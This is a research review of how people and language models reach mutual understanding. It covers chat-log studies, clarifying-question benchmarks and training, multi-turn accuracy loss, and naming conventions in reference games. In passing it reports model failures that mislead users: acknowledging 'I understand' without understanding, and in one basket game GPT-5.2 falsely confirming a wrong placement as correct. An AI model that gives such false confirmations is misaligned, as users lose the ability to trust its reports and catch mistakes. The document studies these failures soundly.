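Writing the next message in someone else's conversation is different from having one's own, so Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real use. One set, WildChat, contains conversations with several OpenAI models, which people could use for free in return for sharing the logs. The other came from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which also ran on OpenAI models. The researchers compared these logs with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which one person plays the assistant for another.

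Users of the two chatbots repaired a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns, for example by writing that they had wanted JavaScript, not Python. In MultiWOZ, where the assistants were human, users did so in 3 percent. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7 percent of sessions restarted a request from the previous half hour. The models "overresponded", supplying more than the user had reasonably asked for, in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants.

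In the study's best-known result, models were three times less likely than people to initiate clarification and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. Both figures compare the models with their own users. Users clarified in 6 percent of their turns and models in 2 percent, but the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 percent. The figure for follow-ups partly reflects the difference in roles, because users naturally make requests like "Can you make it longer?", which count as follow-ups. But MultiWOZ users made only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as their human assistants, although this comparison is also rough because the tasks were different. The best evidence that the models should have checked more is how often their users had to correct them.

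Failures also tended to recur within a conversation. In WildChat, 12 percent of user messages dealt with a failure, but this rose to 30 percent when the user's previous message had also dealt with one. Messages that built on a success tended to follow one another too. An early failure therefore predicts later ones. It may not cause them, because a difficult request can go wrong at every step.

### The RIFTS benchmark

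Shaikh and colleagues turned these logs into a test called RIFTS, with 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. They trained a small model to predict from a message what the user would do next, and kept the messages for which its prediction was both confident and correct. The predicted behaviour determines what a model should do in its first reply:

- If the user was likely to build on the answer, as with a request to name a blog, the model should ask a follow-up question.
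- If the user was likely to correct or clarify something, as with a piece of code and no instruction, it should ask for clarification.
- If the user was likely to do neither, as with a precise programming question, it should just answer.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, scored 23 percent on average. They acted correctly in 96 percent of the tasks that needed no question and in 2 percent of those that needed one. About a quarter of the tasks need no question, so a model that never asked one would score about the same.

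The models scored low because they rarely asked for clarification, but a reply that RIFTS marks as wrong may still be useful. For example, RIFTS counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a message that calls for clarification, yet many people would be happy with a short list of causes. The messages also reflect the failures of the models behind WildChat. The scores date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. Tests that give a model its task in pieces provide better evidence.

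### What "I understand" is worth

In the logs, models acknowledged more than people did, often by putting a phrase like "I understand" in front of an answer. Shaikh and colleagues warn that this gives users a false sense that the model has understood. The earlier study found that GPT-3.5 hardly acknowledged anything, but it did not count acknowledgments that came with an answer, and models seldom gave an acknowledgment alone.

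An acknowledgment is evidence of understanding only if a system is less likely to give it after misunderstanding a request. Suppose a system interprets 80 of 100 requests correctly, and writes "I understand" in 76 of those 80 cases and in 19 of the 20 it gets wrong. Of the 95 users who read "I understand", 76 have been understood, which is 80 percent, the same as the rate for all requests. Suppose instead that the system names the file it is about to change, and names the right one in 76 of the 80 cases and, by luck, in 2 of the other 20. Of the 78 users who see the right name, 76 have been understood, or about 97 percent.

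These numbers are invented. "I understand" also fails Traum's test for a relevant next turn, because it would fit equally well after almost any request. People say "uh huh" without understanding too, but they risk embarrassment if someone finds out, and their faces may show that they haven't understood.

A paraphrase is better evidence of understanding if it adds a detail that could be wrong, because the sender can then notice a misunderstanding. Suppose a user writes of a surgeon, "She's been up since four, so go easy at lunch." If the model replies that it will plan a gentle lunch because she has had an early start, the user can't tell who the model thinks she is or how it interprets "go easy." If it replies that it will plan a short lunch because a two-year-old will need her nap, the user can see at once that it has mistaken the surgeon for a toddler.

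Correct action is usually even stronger evidence, since the system has to use what it was told. A user who asks a system to remove duplicate customers from a list could first look at the rows it proposes to delete. If those rows include a father and son with the same name, she knows the system is matching only names. She would not have learned this from a list without such a pair, so the best check is a case where the likely misreading and the correct reading give different results.

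Elizabeth and colleagues point out that success at a task can be an ambiguous sign of grounding, because it doesn't show how the partners succeeded. The assistants that recommended driving to the car wash for the wrong reasons are an example. A record of grounding acts shows that partners performed checks, but not whether they ended up with the same understanding.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

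People often start with a vague request and add details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) imitated this by splitting complete instructions into several messages. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay will take to get ready, then supplies the facts one at a time. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers one message too soon will get three hours.

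Researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with another model playing the user. Scores were 39 percent lower on average when the user gave the instruction in pieces over several messages than when the user gave it all at once. When one message contained all the pieces, models kept 95 percent of the score they got with the original instruction, so rewording the instruction as pieces was not the main cause of the drop.

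The conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) ran each task ten times per model to see whether models had become less able or less consistent. It defines aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile of the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16 percent but more than doubled unreliability, so that a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points out of 100. Models could often still solve the task, but their success depended heavily on how the conversation happened to go.

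Laban and colleagues trace much of this to early answers. A model fills in missing details with assumptions and proposes a full solution, then relies on that solution even after the user supplies the real details. This is a form of false common ground, which means treating something as agreed when the other party never accepted it, such as the assumption that snowballs don't melt. Reasoning models did no better, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two messages were enough to cause the problem.

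Telling a model to expect incomplete instructions raised scores by only about 1 percent. Repeating all the earlier details in each message recovered 15 to 20 percent. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to summarize everything they have requested, then start a new conversation with that summary.

The simulated users were more helpful than real ones in that they always supplied every detail eventually. But they mostly gave the next piece of information, whereas a real user who saw "three hours" might object immediately. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones, but have not tested this.

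Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported a retest in February 2026, in which the average loss fell from 39 to 33 percent. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues tested five models on the same kinds of task in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 when the instruction came in pieces, Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 and the older GPT-4o lost 0.193. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because these losses are in points rather than percentages, and because Li and colleagues scored only the last reply, while Laban and colleagues counted the best one.

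Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies cause its later mistakes, which they could not determine from the WildChat logs. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51 percent of the failures but turned 15 percent of the successes into failures. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. Replacing the replies greatly improved results on tasks that required calling the right software functions, but worsened them on programming tasks, where earlier drafts may contain useful work. Filler as long as the original replies worked equally well, so the gain did not come from shortening the conversations.

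Training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to wait until it has all the details, then answer as it would have if they had come in one message. The paper tested the method on five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reports that it largely closes the gap. In all these tests, however, each message only adds to the ones before it. Laban expects larger losses when users change their minds, because the model then has to discard something the user actually said.

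## Clarifying questions: when to ask and what asking achieves

A model that lacks a detail can ask for it instead of guessing. People ask for clarification fairly rarely. Purver, Ginzburg and Healey, in *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, searched about 150,000 words of transcribed British speech for clarification requests. These made up just under 4 percent of sentences in everyday conversation, and just under 3 percent when the count included settings such as lessons and business meetings. About 35 percent of the requests concerned the words themselves, as when someone hasn't heard properly. About 15 percent asked what a word or phrase referred to, and nearly half checked what the speaker was asking or claiming.

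The rate at which people ask for clarification is a poor target for a model. Rieser and Moore found that people ask differently in task-oriented dialogue than in everyday talk, and that the type of dialogue, the medium and the quality of the channel all affect when they ask. A model reading typed text never mishears a word, but its task may be one where mistakes are common. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) returned to their block puzzle, in which a person tells a model which pieces to place. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 3.5 percent of turns, about as often as people do in conversation, yet 47 percent of the pieces it placed were wrong.

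### When a question is worth its cost

In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed that software should take account of its uncertainty about a user's goals, and should weigh the cost of a question against its benefit. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the benefit as a value of information:

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

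Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, and U(y) is how useful the result y would be to the user. The first term is how well the system can be expected to do after asking, averaged over the possible answers. The second is how well it can be expected to do if it responds now. The system should ask if the difference outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

A clarifying question is useful only if its answer could change the result. Suppose someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue. It is probably worth asking what wood the table should be made of, but hardly worth asking what food should be on it.

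When a request has just two readings, the rule becomes simple. The system should ask if

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the probability of the likelier reading, L is the time a wrong guess wastes, and c is the time a question takes. Suppose p is 0.7 and a question takes one minute. If a wrong guess wastes 20 minutes, acting at once loses 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average, so the system should ask. If a wrong guess wastes only 2 minutes, the average loss is 0.6 minutes and the system should act. The two options break even at 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

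This version assumes that a right guess wastes no time, that the two possible wrong guesses waste the same amount, that the user notices a wrong guess, and that the answer settles the matter. The last assumption is often false. In one of Purver and colleagues' transcripts, a man mentions "spunyarn" and his listener asks "Spunyarn?" He confirms the word, so the listener has to ask again to learn that it is a kind of tarred rope. Rodríguez and Schlangen (2004) found in *Form, Intonation and Function of Clarification Requests in German task-oriented spoken dialogues* that intonation can help to show what a spoken question is about, but a typed question has no intonation. If a question settles the matter in only half of cases, it still saves 3 of the 6 minutes in the first example. With a five-minute mistake, it would save only 0.75 minutes and no longer be worth asking.

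The rule also needs a realistic value for p. In the puzzle, GPT-4.1 assigned its choices an average probability of 0.97, but only 53 percent were right. If a mistake takes 20 minutes, a p of 0.97 gives an expected loss of 0.6 minutes, so the model would act without asking. Using its actual accuracy of 0.53 gives an expected loss of 9.4 minutes, so it should ask.

Poelitz and colleagues got a better estimate by asking the model separately how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the right one. Its average confidence then fell to 0.55, but the estimates still didn't reliably show which choices were wrong. A randomly picked right placement had higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one about 65 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. GPT-4.1 and two newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, became less certain when instructions were vague. But when the researchers added pieces that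 resembled the target, errors rose from 19 to 50 percent. The models tended to settle on one lookalike, and their stated uncertainty hardly changed. A model that followed the rule using these estimates would ask about a vague instruction but often fail to ask when a lookalike misled it.

### Training a model to ask

Preference training discourages clarifying questions partly because raters judge a question before anyone has answered it. One remedy is to let the conversation continue and then judge the result.

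*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) trains models using simulated users who send the same question but may mean different things by it. Suppose five users ask about "football" and three mean the American game. A direct answer about American football satisfies only those three. If the model asks which sport they mean, it can satisfy all five once they reply, so training favours asking. If all five mean the same sport, either response can satisfy everyone, and the method breaks the tie in favour of the direct answer.

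The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained with the method scored 4 to 5 percent higher than models trained on ordinary preferences on how well their answers matched what different users wanted. They were also about 3 percent more accurate at deciding whether to ask a question. But the method counts the user's effort only to break ties, so it ranks a question that helps one user in a hundred above a direct answer, even though the other 99 also have to reply to it.

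*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) includes effort in the score. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. Each continuation's score is success at the task plus another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. The reply's reward is the average score across continuations. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The trained model first asks about the user's preferences, and its code passes every test. The untrained model's first reply scored higher on immediate helpfulness, but the trained model's questions earned a much higher reward based on the later conversation.

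The table compares three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, in conversations with simulated users.

| Task | Untrained | Instructed to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: similarity to the intended document, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Training helped on all three tasks, though the model still failed most of the programming and mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of the three versions of the model. People who used the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and took 10.4 percent less time than those who used the untrained one. The version that was only instructed to ask questions was the slowest, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

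### Making a few questions count

M R and colleagues trained an assistant, based on the open model Qwen3-8B, to make good use of a limited number of questions. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request. The assistant could ask a simulated user one question per hidden detail. It then wrote a full description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained.

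With a user who answered every question, the untrained model recovered 27.7 percent of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2 percent. When neither could ask questions, both recovered about 14 percent, so the trained model had improved by learning to ask better questions rather than to guess better. When the trained models could decide for themselves when to stop asking, they usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

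In a study with 76 people, each participant saw a target picture, wrote a request for it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They answered 2.8 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. Rounds with the trained assistant took 440 seconds, compared with 534 for the untrained one, and the final images improved more. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so participants read and wrote more in total. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how much work it takes to answer them. Participants could see the target picture throughout, and someone with only a rough idea of what they want may find such detailed questions harder to answer.

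### Timing in long tasks

The value of an answer to a clarifying question can change as an agent works through a task with many steps. An agent preparing a quarterly report might take 30 actions using the wrong table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, explain this with a quantity they call commitment. For a missing piece of information d, commitment C_d(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on it. The value of learning d at that time is then limited by

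VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0) × (1 − C_d(t))

If 60 percent of the actions so far depended on the missing information, at most 40 percent of that information's original value is left. The formula treats these actions as irreversible, which is true of a sent email but not of most edits to a file.

The researchers measured the effect by removing information from tasks and supplying it in a message after the agent had completed a set share of its expected actions. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the experiment measures how much an answer helps, whether or not the agent would have asked. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 added for the tool-use tasks. The table shows how often, in percent, an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means that the instruction didn't make clear what the agent should produce, and "input" means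 that it didn't say which data to use.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, code repair | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, code repair | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

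In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early helped a great deal, but most of that benefit was gone by 30 percent of the way through. In code repair, late information still helped. According to the paper's abstract, clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but only the second of these four rows shows a clear drop below the first column. Each row is also based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, which may explain why code repair with a missing goal went better at 70 percent than at 50. In a third set of tasks, set in a simulated office, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, so timing made little visible difference.

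Gulati and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal within their first few actions and ask about inputs before the halfway point. In the simulated office, the agents that asked questions asked their first one 43 to 50 percent of the way through on average, which is late for a question about the goal. An agent can also ask too soon. The agent in the online shop, for example, could learn more from the payment records than from the owner. It makes sense for an agent to check whatever is quick to read first, and to ask before starting work that depends on the answer.

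### Feeling understood and checking less

A clarifying question also affects how people treat the answer that follows. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half the people two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half straight away.

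Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. The lock, for example, had to be working within a week, but people could choose to install it themselves or have someone do it. Each person saw three answers. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke exactly one. For someone who wanted to install the lock themselves, a faulty answer might recommend a lock they could install but that took two weeks to arrive. People could spot the mistake by comparing the answer with the requirements on the screen.

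| | Not asked | Asked |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the mistake in a faulty answer | 38% | 30% |

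All these differences were statistically significant except the last. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly either. Among people who had answered questions, 60 percent accepted a faulty answer when the mistake was in the part the assistant had asked about, and 43 percent did when it was in the other part.

People whom the assistant questioned felt better understood and checked less, but whether the questions themselves caused this is less certain. These people also got answers that matched their stated preferences, while the others got answers based on randomly chosen preferences and had more reason to look for changes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate the two effects. The people who were questioned may also have read the answers faster because they had already thought about the options. Researchers could test whether the questions themselves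 matter by adding a group that states the same preferences in the first message and receives the same tailored answers without being questioned.

Grounding is a plausible explanation. When the assistant asks about installation and then follows the reply, it gives good evidence that it has understood the preference. People may then treat the whole subject of installation as settled, even though following the reply is not evidence that the assistant has met the deadline.

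People accepted more answers, both correct and faulty, when the system asked questions. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so the figures do not show that people became worse at telling good answers from bad. Whether the higher acceptance does harm depends on how many mistakes the questions prevent. People accepted 52 percent of faulty answers with questions and 39 percent without, so questions would have to reduce the number of faulty answers by a quarter to keep the number of accepted mistakes the same. The experiment could not test whether they do, because the researchers fixed the share of faulty answers in advance.

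### Burdensome questions and silent mistakes

One objection to training models to ask clarifying questions is that the questions will annoy people. When Wu and colleagues tested their trained model on questions from another collection, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4o. It also did so on 28 percent of the clear ones, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4o. If one request in ten is ambiguous, then over 1,000 requests the trained model would ask about 37 more useful questions than GPT-4o and 210 more needless ones. If each question takes a minute, the extra useful ones would have to save an average of nearly seven minutes each to make up for the time spent on all the extra questions.

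Well-chosen questions are less of a burden. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, participants answered only two questions per decision, each with two options. They rated the effort 2.8 out of 7 on average, and the questions' usefulness about 8 out of 10.

An AI system that doesn't ask may guess wrong without anyone noticing. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns from the block puzzle in which GPT-4.1 had placed a piece, and asked whether they would accept each move. Only about 36 percent of these moves were correct. Five groups saw the same moves with different information.

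| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with an expression of doubt on some of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The original message and the board itself | 65% | 30% |
| Message and description, with doubt wherever the model's own estimate was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

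With only the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The model often repeated the person's vague words, which gave people nothing to check. Expressions of doubt helped a great deal when the researchers, who knew the correct piece, added them to wrong moves. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the doubt appeared, it also appeared on correct moves, and people rejected more of those moves.

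The study tested descriptions and doubts, not questions, and participants' decisions had no effect on the puzzle. Even so, it shows why it matters whether users notice a wrong guess. In the earlier example, a mistake that wasted 2 minutes wasn't worth a question. But the mistake might waste 2 minutes only if the user catches it at once, and 20 minutes otherwise. If users miss 78 percent of such mistakes, a wrong guess wastes 0.22 × 2 + 0.78 × 20, or about 16 minutes on average. The expected loss from acting without asking then rises from 0.6 to 4.8 minutes, and the one-minute question becomes worthwhile.

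A system can also act and state exactly what it did. In the puzzle, this description added only about five words to a message, and people accepted far fewer wrong moves. By the same calculation, it would reduce the expected loss to 3.7 minutes, so a question would still be better here. The description would be enough for a mistake that is easy to undo even when the user finds it late. It is also useful after a question. For example, someone who has just told an assistant that they want to install a lock themselves still needs to see the delivery date next to the deadline.

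## Agreeing on names for things over repeated exchanges

In the block puzzle, a precise description of a piece helped people notice when GPT-4.1 had chosen the wrong one. Two people who kept returning to the same piece would soon stop describing it in full and settle on a short name that both understood, even if nobody else did. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how pairs arrive at such names, and researchers now give language models the same kind of task.

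### From a description to a name

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated two students at tables with an opaque screen between them. Both students had the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram, an abstract figure made of simple geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had them in a random order and had to rearrange them by following the director's descriptions. The pair then repeated the task with the same figures in new orders.

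Over the rounds, long descriptions shrank to a few words. *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) reports word and turn counts for one pair in a later experiment of this kind. The pair needed 54 words and six turns the first time they discussed a certain figure, 11 words and two turns on the third trial, and four words and two turns on the sixth.

The matcher can reject the director's description of a figure or offer a better one, so both partners help choose the short name they eventually use.

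Psychologists call partners' convergence on the same words lexical entrainment. In 1996, Brennan and Clark attributed it to conceptual pacts, which are temporary agreements between particular partners on how to think of a thing and what to call it. A pair that calls a figure "the ice skater" has agreed to see it as a person in motion, while another pair might see it as a bird. In one of Brennan and Clark's studies, people in separate conversations had only about a 10 percent chance of choosing the same term for the same everyday object.

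People may reuse an expression just because they already associate it with the object, and *When conceptual pacts are broken* distinguishes this simpler explanation from pacts. The distinction matters for language models because they can copy any phrase from earlier in a conversation. To show that a model has a pact with its partner, a researcher has to show that its wording depends on what the two have said to each other.

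Neither explanation says why the names get shorter. *From partners to populations* (2021) models this with a speaker who weighs two things:

usefulness of an utterance = how well it informs the partner − what it costs to produce

At first the speaker prefers a long description, because it is more likely to work. Each success makes the speaker more confident that part of the description would be enough. Once a short name informs the partner as well as the long description, the speaker chooses the short name because it takes less effort. So a speaker for whom words take no effort has no reason to shorten a description, even if the partner would understand the short name perfectly well.

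### GPT-5.2 and the twelve baskets

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the card task for people and GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model. LVLMs are large vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The director described 12 baskets one at a time in a text chat. The matcher saw the same 12 mixed with several others and had to put the right ones in order. The baskets had no obvious names, so each pair had to invent some. Each pair played four rounds in the same roles, with the same baskets in different orders, and saw their score after each round. The people knew that their partner might be a person or an AI system, but not which.

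The researchers tested 89 pairs across all four combinations of roles. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off so it would reply quickly.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 |
| Model and model | 18 | 92% | −5.3 |
| Model and person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 |
| Person and model | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |

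Human pairs finished above 90 percent and used about 75 fewer words with each round. By round three, one pair was calling a basket "scary rodent". Another director referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which only their partner could have understood.

Pairs of models were more accurate than pairs of people at first, but their accuracy had fallen to 77 percent by round four. They used about three times as many words as human pairs in the first round, and they used no fewer words in the last round than in the first. A model matcher typically repeated the whole description, such as "the tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles", where a person would write "done" or "got it".

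Accuracy fell fastest when a model directed a person. The model kept adding new words to its descriptions, so it reused less and less of what it had said the round before. In one such pair, the person asked several questions to tell two similar baskets apart and placed the right one in each of the first two rounds. In round three, the model instead described a basket shaped like a cat's head. In round four, it described a basket that the person had already placed. When the person pointed this out, the model replied that the placement was correct.

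Pairs in which a person directed a model used more words and turns than any other kind of pair. In one such pair, the director adopted the model's phrase "little feet" for a rabbit-shaped basket, and by round four had shortened the description to "the front facing rabbit with feet". The model confirmed it as the front-facing rabbit "with red eyes and little feet", putting back a detail the director had dropped.

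Some of these failures had little to do with names. After the first round, model directors sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which lowers the score however good the descriptions are. The instructions may also have contributed to the failures. According to them, feedback from previous rounds "shows DIFFERENT baskets", although the baskets were the same ones in a new order. A model that took this literally would have no reason to reuse an old name. The director was also told to get each placement confirmed, and the matcher to prepare a question on every turn, which may explain many of the unnecessary confirmations. However, the models wrote long messages even though the same instructions called for short ones.

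Zeng and colleagues ran some further games between models, with each variation played only once or twice. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Director and matcher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with itself, main experiment | 92 | 90 | 84 | 77 |
| Simpler instructions | 100 | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| Low reasoning | 100 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| Medium reasoning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
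| High reasoning | 92 | 92 | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 92 | 71 | 75 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 83 | 83 | 75 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 33 | 50 | 50 | 63 |

One basket is worth about 8 points, so most changes in the rows with reasoning amount to a single basket. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground in these games because accuracy did not rise steadily, but a pair that starts at 92 or 100 percent can hardly improve. All three reasoning settings also ended above 90 percent, which suggests that the decline in the main experiment came partly from switching reasoning off. These pairs still used more than 1,100 words a round. In the one game with high reasoning, the number of words describing baskets fell by half, from 663 to 327, while the total fell only from 1,981 to 1,809, but a single game can't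 show whether that would happen again.

Games between models from different companies went worse than games between two copies of GPT-5.2. Models from different companies may see or describe the baskets differently. The researchers also developed the instructions using OpenAI's models, so the other companies' models may have had trouble with the instructions rather than with their partners.

### Models that agree with each other but not with people

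Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested pairs of models and got a very different result. They used ten tangrams and GPT-5 with low reasoning. In each turn the director sent one description, the matcher chose a figure without being able to ask questions, and both then saw whether the choice was right. The partners swapped roles after every turn, and each figure came up once in each of five blocks of ten turns.

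| Pair | Accuracy, first block to last | Words per description |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 at first, 6 at the end |
| Two models | 56% to 99% | 58 at first, 56 at the end |
| Person and model | 54% to 70% | About 30 at the end |

Two copies of GPT-5 understood each other poorly at first but hardly made a mistake by the fourth block. Their poor start shows that they needed feedback to learn which descriptions worked, and that having the same training was not enough. The two studies differ in many ways that could explain why Zeng and colleagues' model pairs got worse. In Jones and colleagues' game, the models had some reasoning, were told the result of each description immediately, took both roles, and did not have to keep 12 baskets in order.

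The mixed pairs improved but finished far behind both other groups. One reason may be that people and models described the figures differently. In human pairs, 68 percent of descriptions were analogies like "the ice skater" and 12 percent were purely geometric. In model pairs, only 5 percent were analogies, and the rest were purely geometric or mixed analogy with geometry. When GPT-5 directed a person, it also didn't stick significantly more closely to its last description of a figure if that description had worked than if it had failed, whereas other directors did.

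Jones and colleagues then tried to remove the difference in style. They told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Its messages to people became about as short as those in human pairs, and accuracy improved slightly. But mixed pairs were still much less accurate than human pairs and reused fewer words. Given the same instructions, two copies of GPT-5 playing together reached high accuracy using short names.

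So GPT-5 could arrive at short shared names, but mostly with another copy of itself. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret the figures similarly before they can build on each other's descriptions. A person who reads "leaping dancer" has to find the figure that looks most like one, and two people are more likely to agree on that than a person and a model are. The ability to form such names would then depend on the pair rather than on either partner alone. The experiment didn't measure how each partner saw the figures, so this remains an explanation after the fact.

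### Testing whether matching words reflect a pact

The model pairs also reused far more words from one block to the next than human pairs did. Jones and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of words two descriptions share by the number of distinct words across both. Shortening "leaping dancer with raised arm" to "leaping dancer" scores 2/5, or 0.4, even though this is how a pair arrives at a short name. A model that repeats a 56-word description almost word for word scores close to 1, so a high score doesn't show that partners have agreed on anything.

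In June 2026, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, introduced a control for this problem. They compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 models with recordings of 42 human pairs playing a similar game. One player saw a board of 20 coloured tangram pieces with one of them marked, and described it so that the other could pick it out. The researchers then made up artificial pairs from people who had never spoken to each other, and did the same with the models. For the human pairs, the method works like this:

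1. Take a round in which one pair talks about a certain shape.
2. Find a round in which a different pair talks about the same shape at nearly the same point in their session. Where possible, the two rounds should also have a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
3. Treat the two rounds as if they came from one pair, and repeat this for further rounds from the same two pairs.
4. Find the words and phrases that both speakers use, counting close variants such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape" as the same.
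5. Compare how often these shared expressions occur in real and artificial pairs.

Suppose one pair has come to call a shape "the batman" and another calls it "the crown". An artificial pair made of one speaker from each will not share a word for the shape, even though both speakers have experience with it and are playing the same game. The artificial pair lacks only a shared history. Matching words should therefore be much rarer in artificial pairs than in real ones if they come from a pact, but about as common if they come from the task or from the speakers' general habits.

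In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained a shared expression. Such turns were rare in artificial human pairs, and the odds of finding one were nearly seven times higher in real pairs. Models used shared expressions about as often in artificial pairs, where the two models had never exchanged a message (98.2 percent of turns), as in real pairs (97.9 percent).

This is mostly because the models' turns were about eight times as long as people's. One model described a piece as a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". Another long description of the same piece would almost certainly share some of those words, whoever wrote it. Such descriptions also give the guesser enough detail to find the piece without an agreed name. That is how the models succeeded in 95 percent of rounds, compared with 99.8 percent for people.

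The control shows that the models' matching words are not evidence of a pact, but it can't rule one out. Because 98 percent of turns in artificial pairs contain a shared expression, real pairs could hardly score higher even if they had formed pacts. A second measure, the amount of shared wording partners used over time, was slightly higher for real model pairs than for artificial ones in the middle of their sessions.

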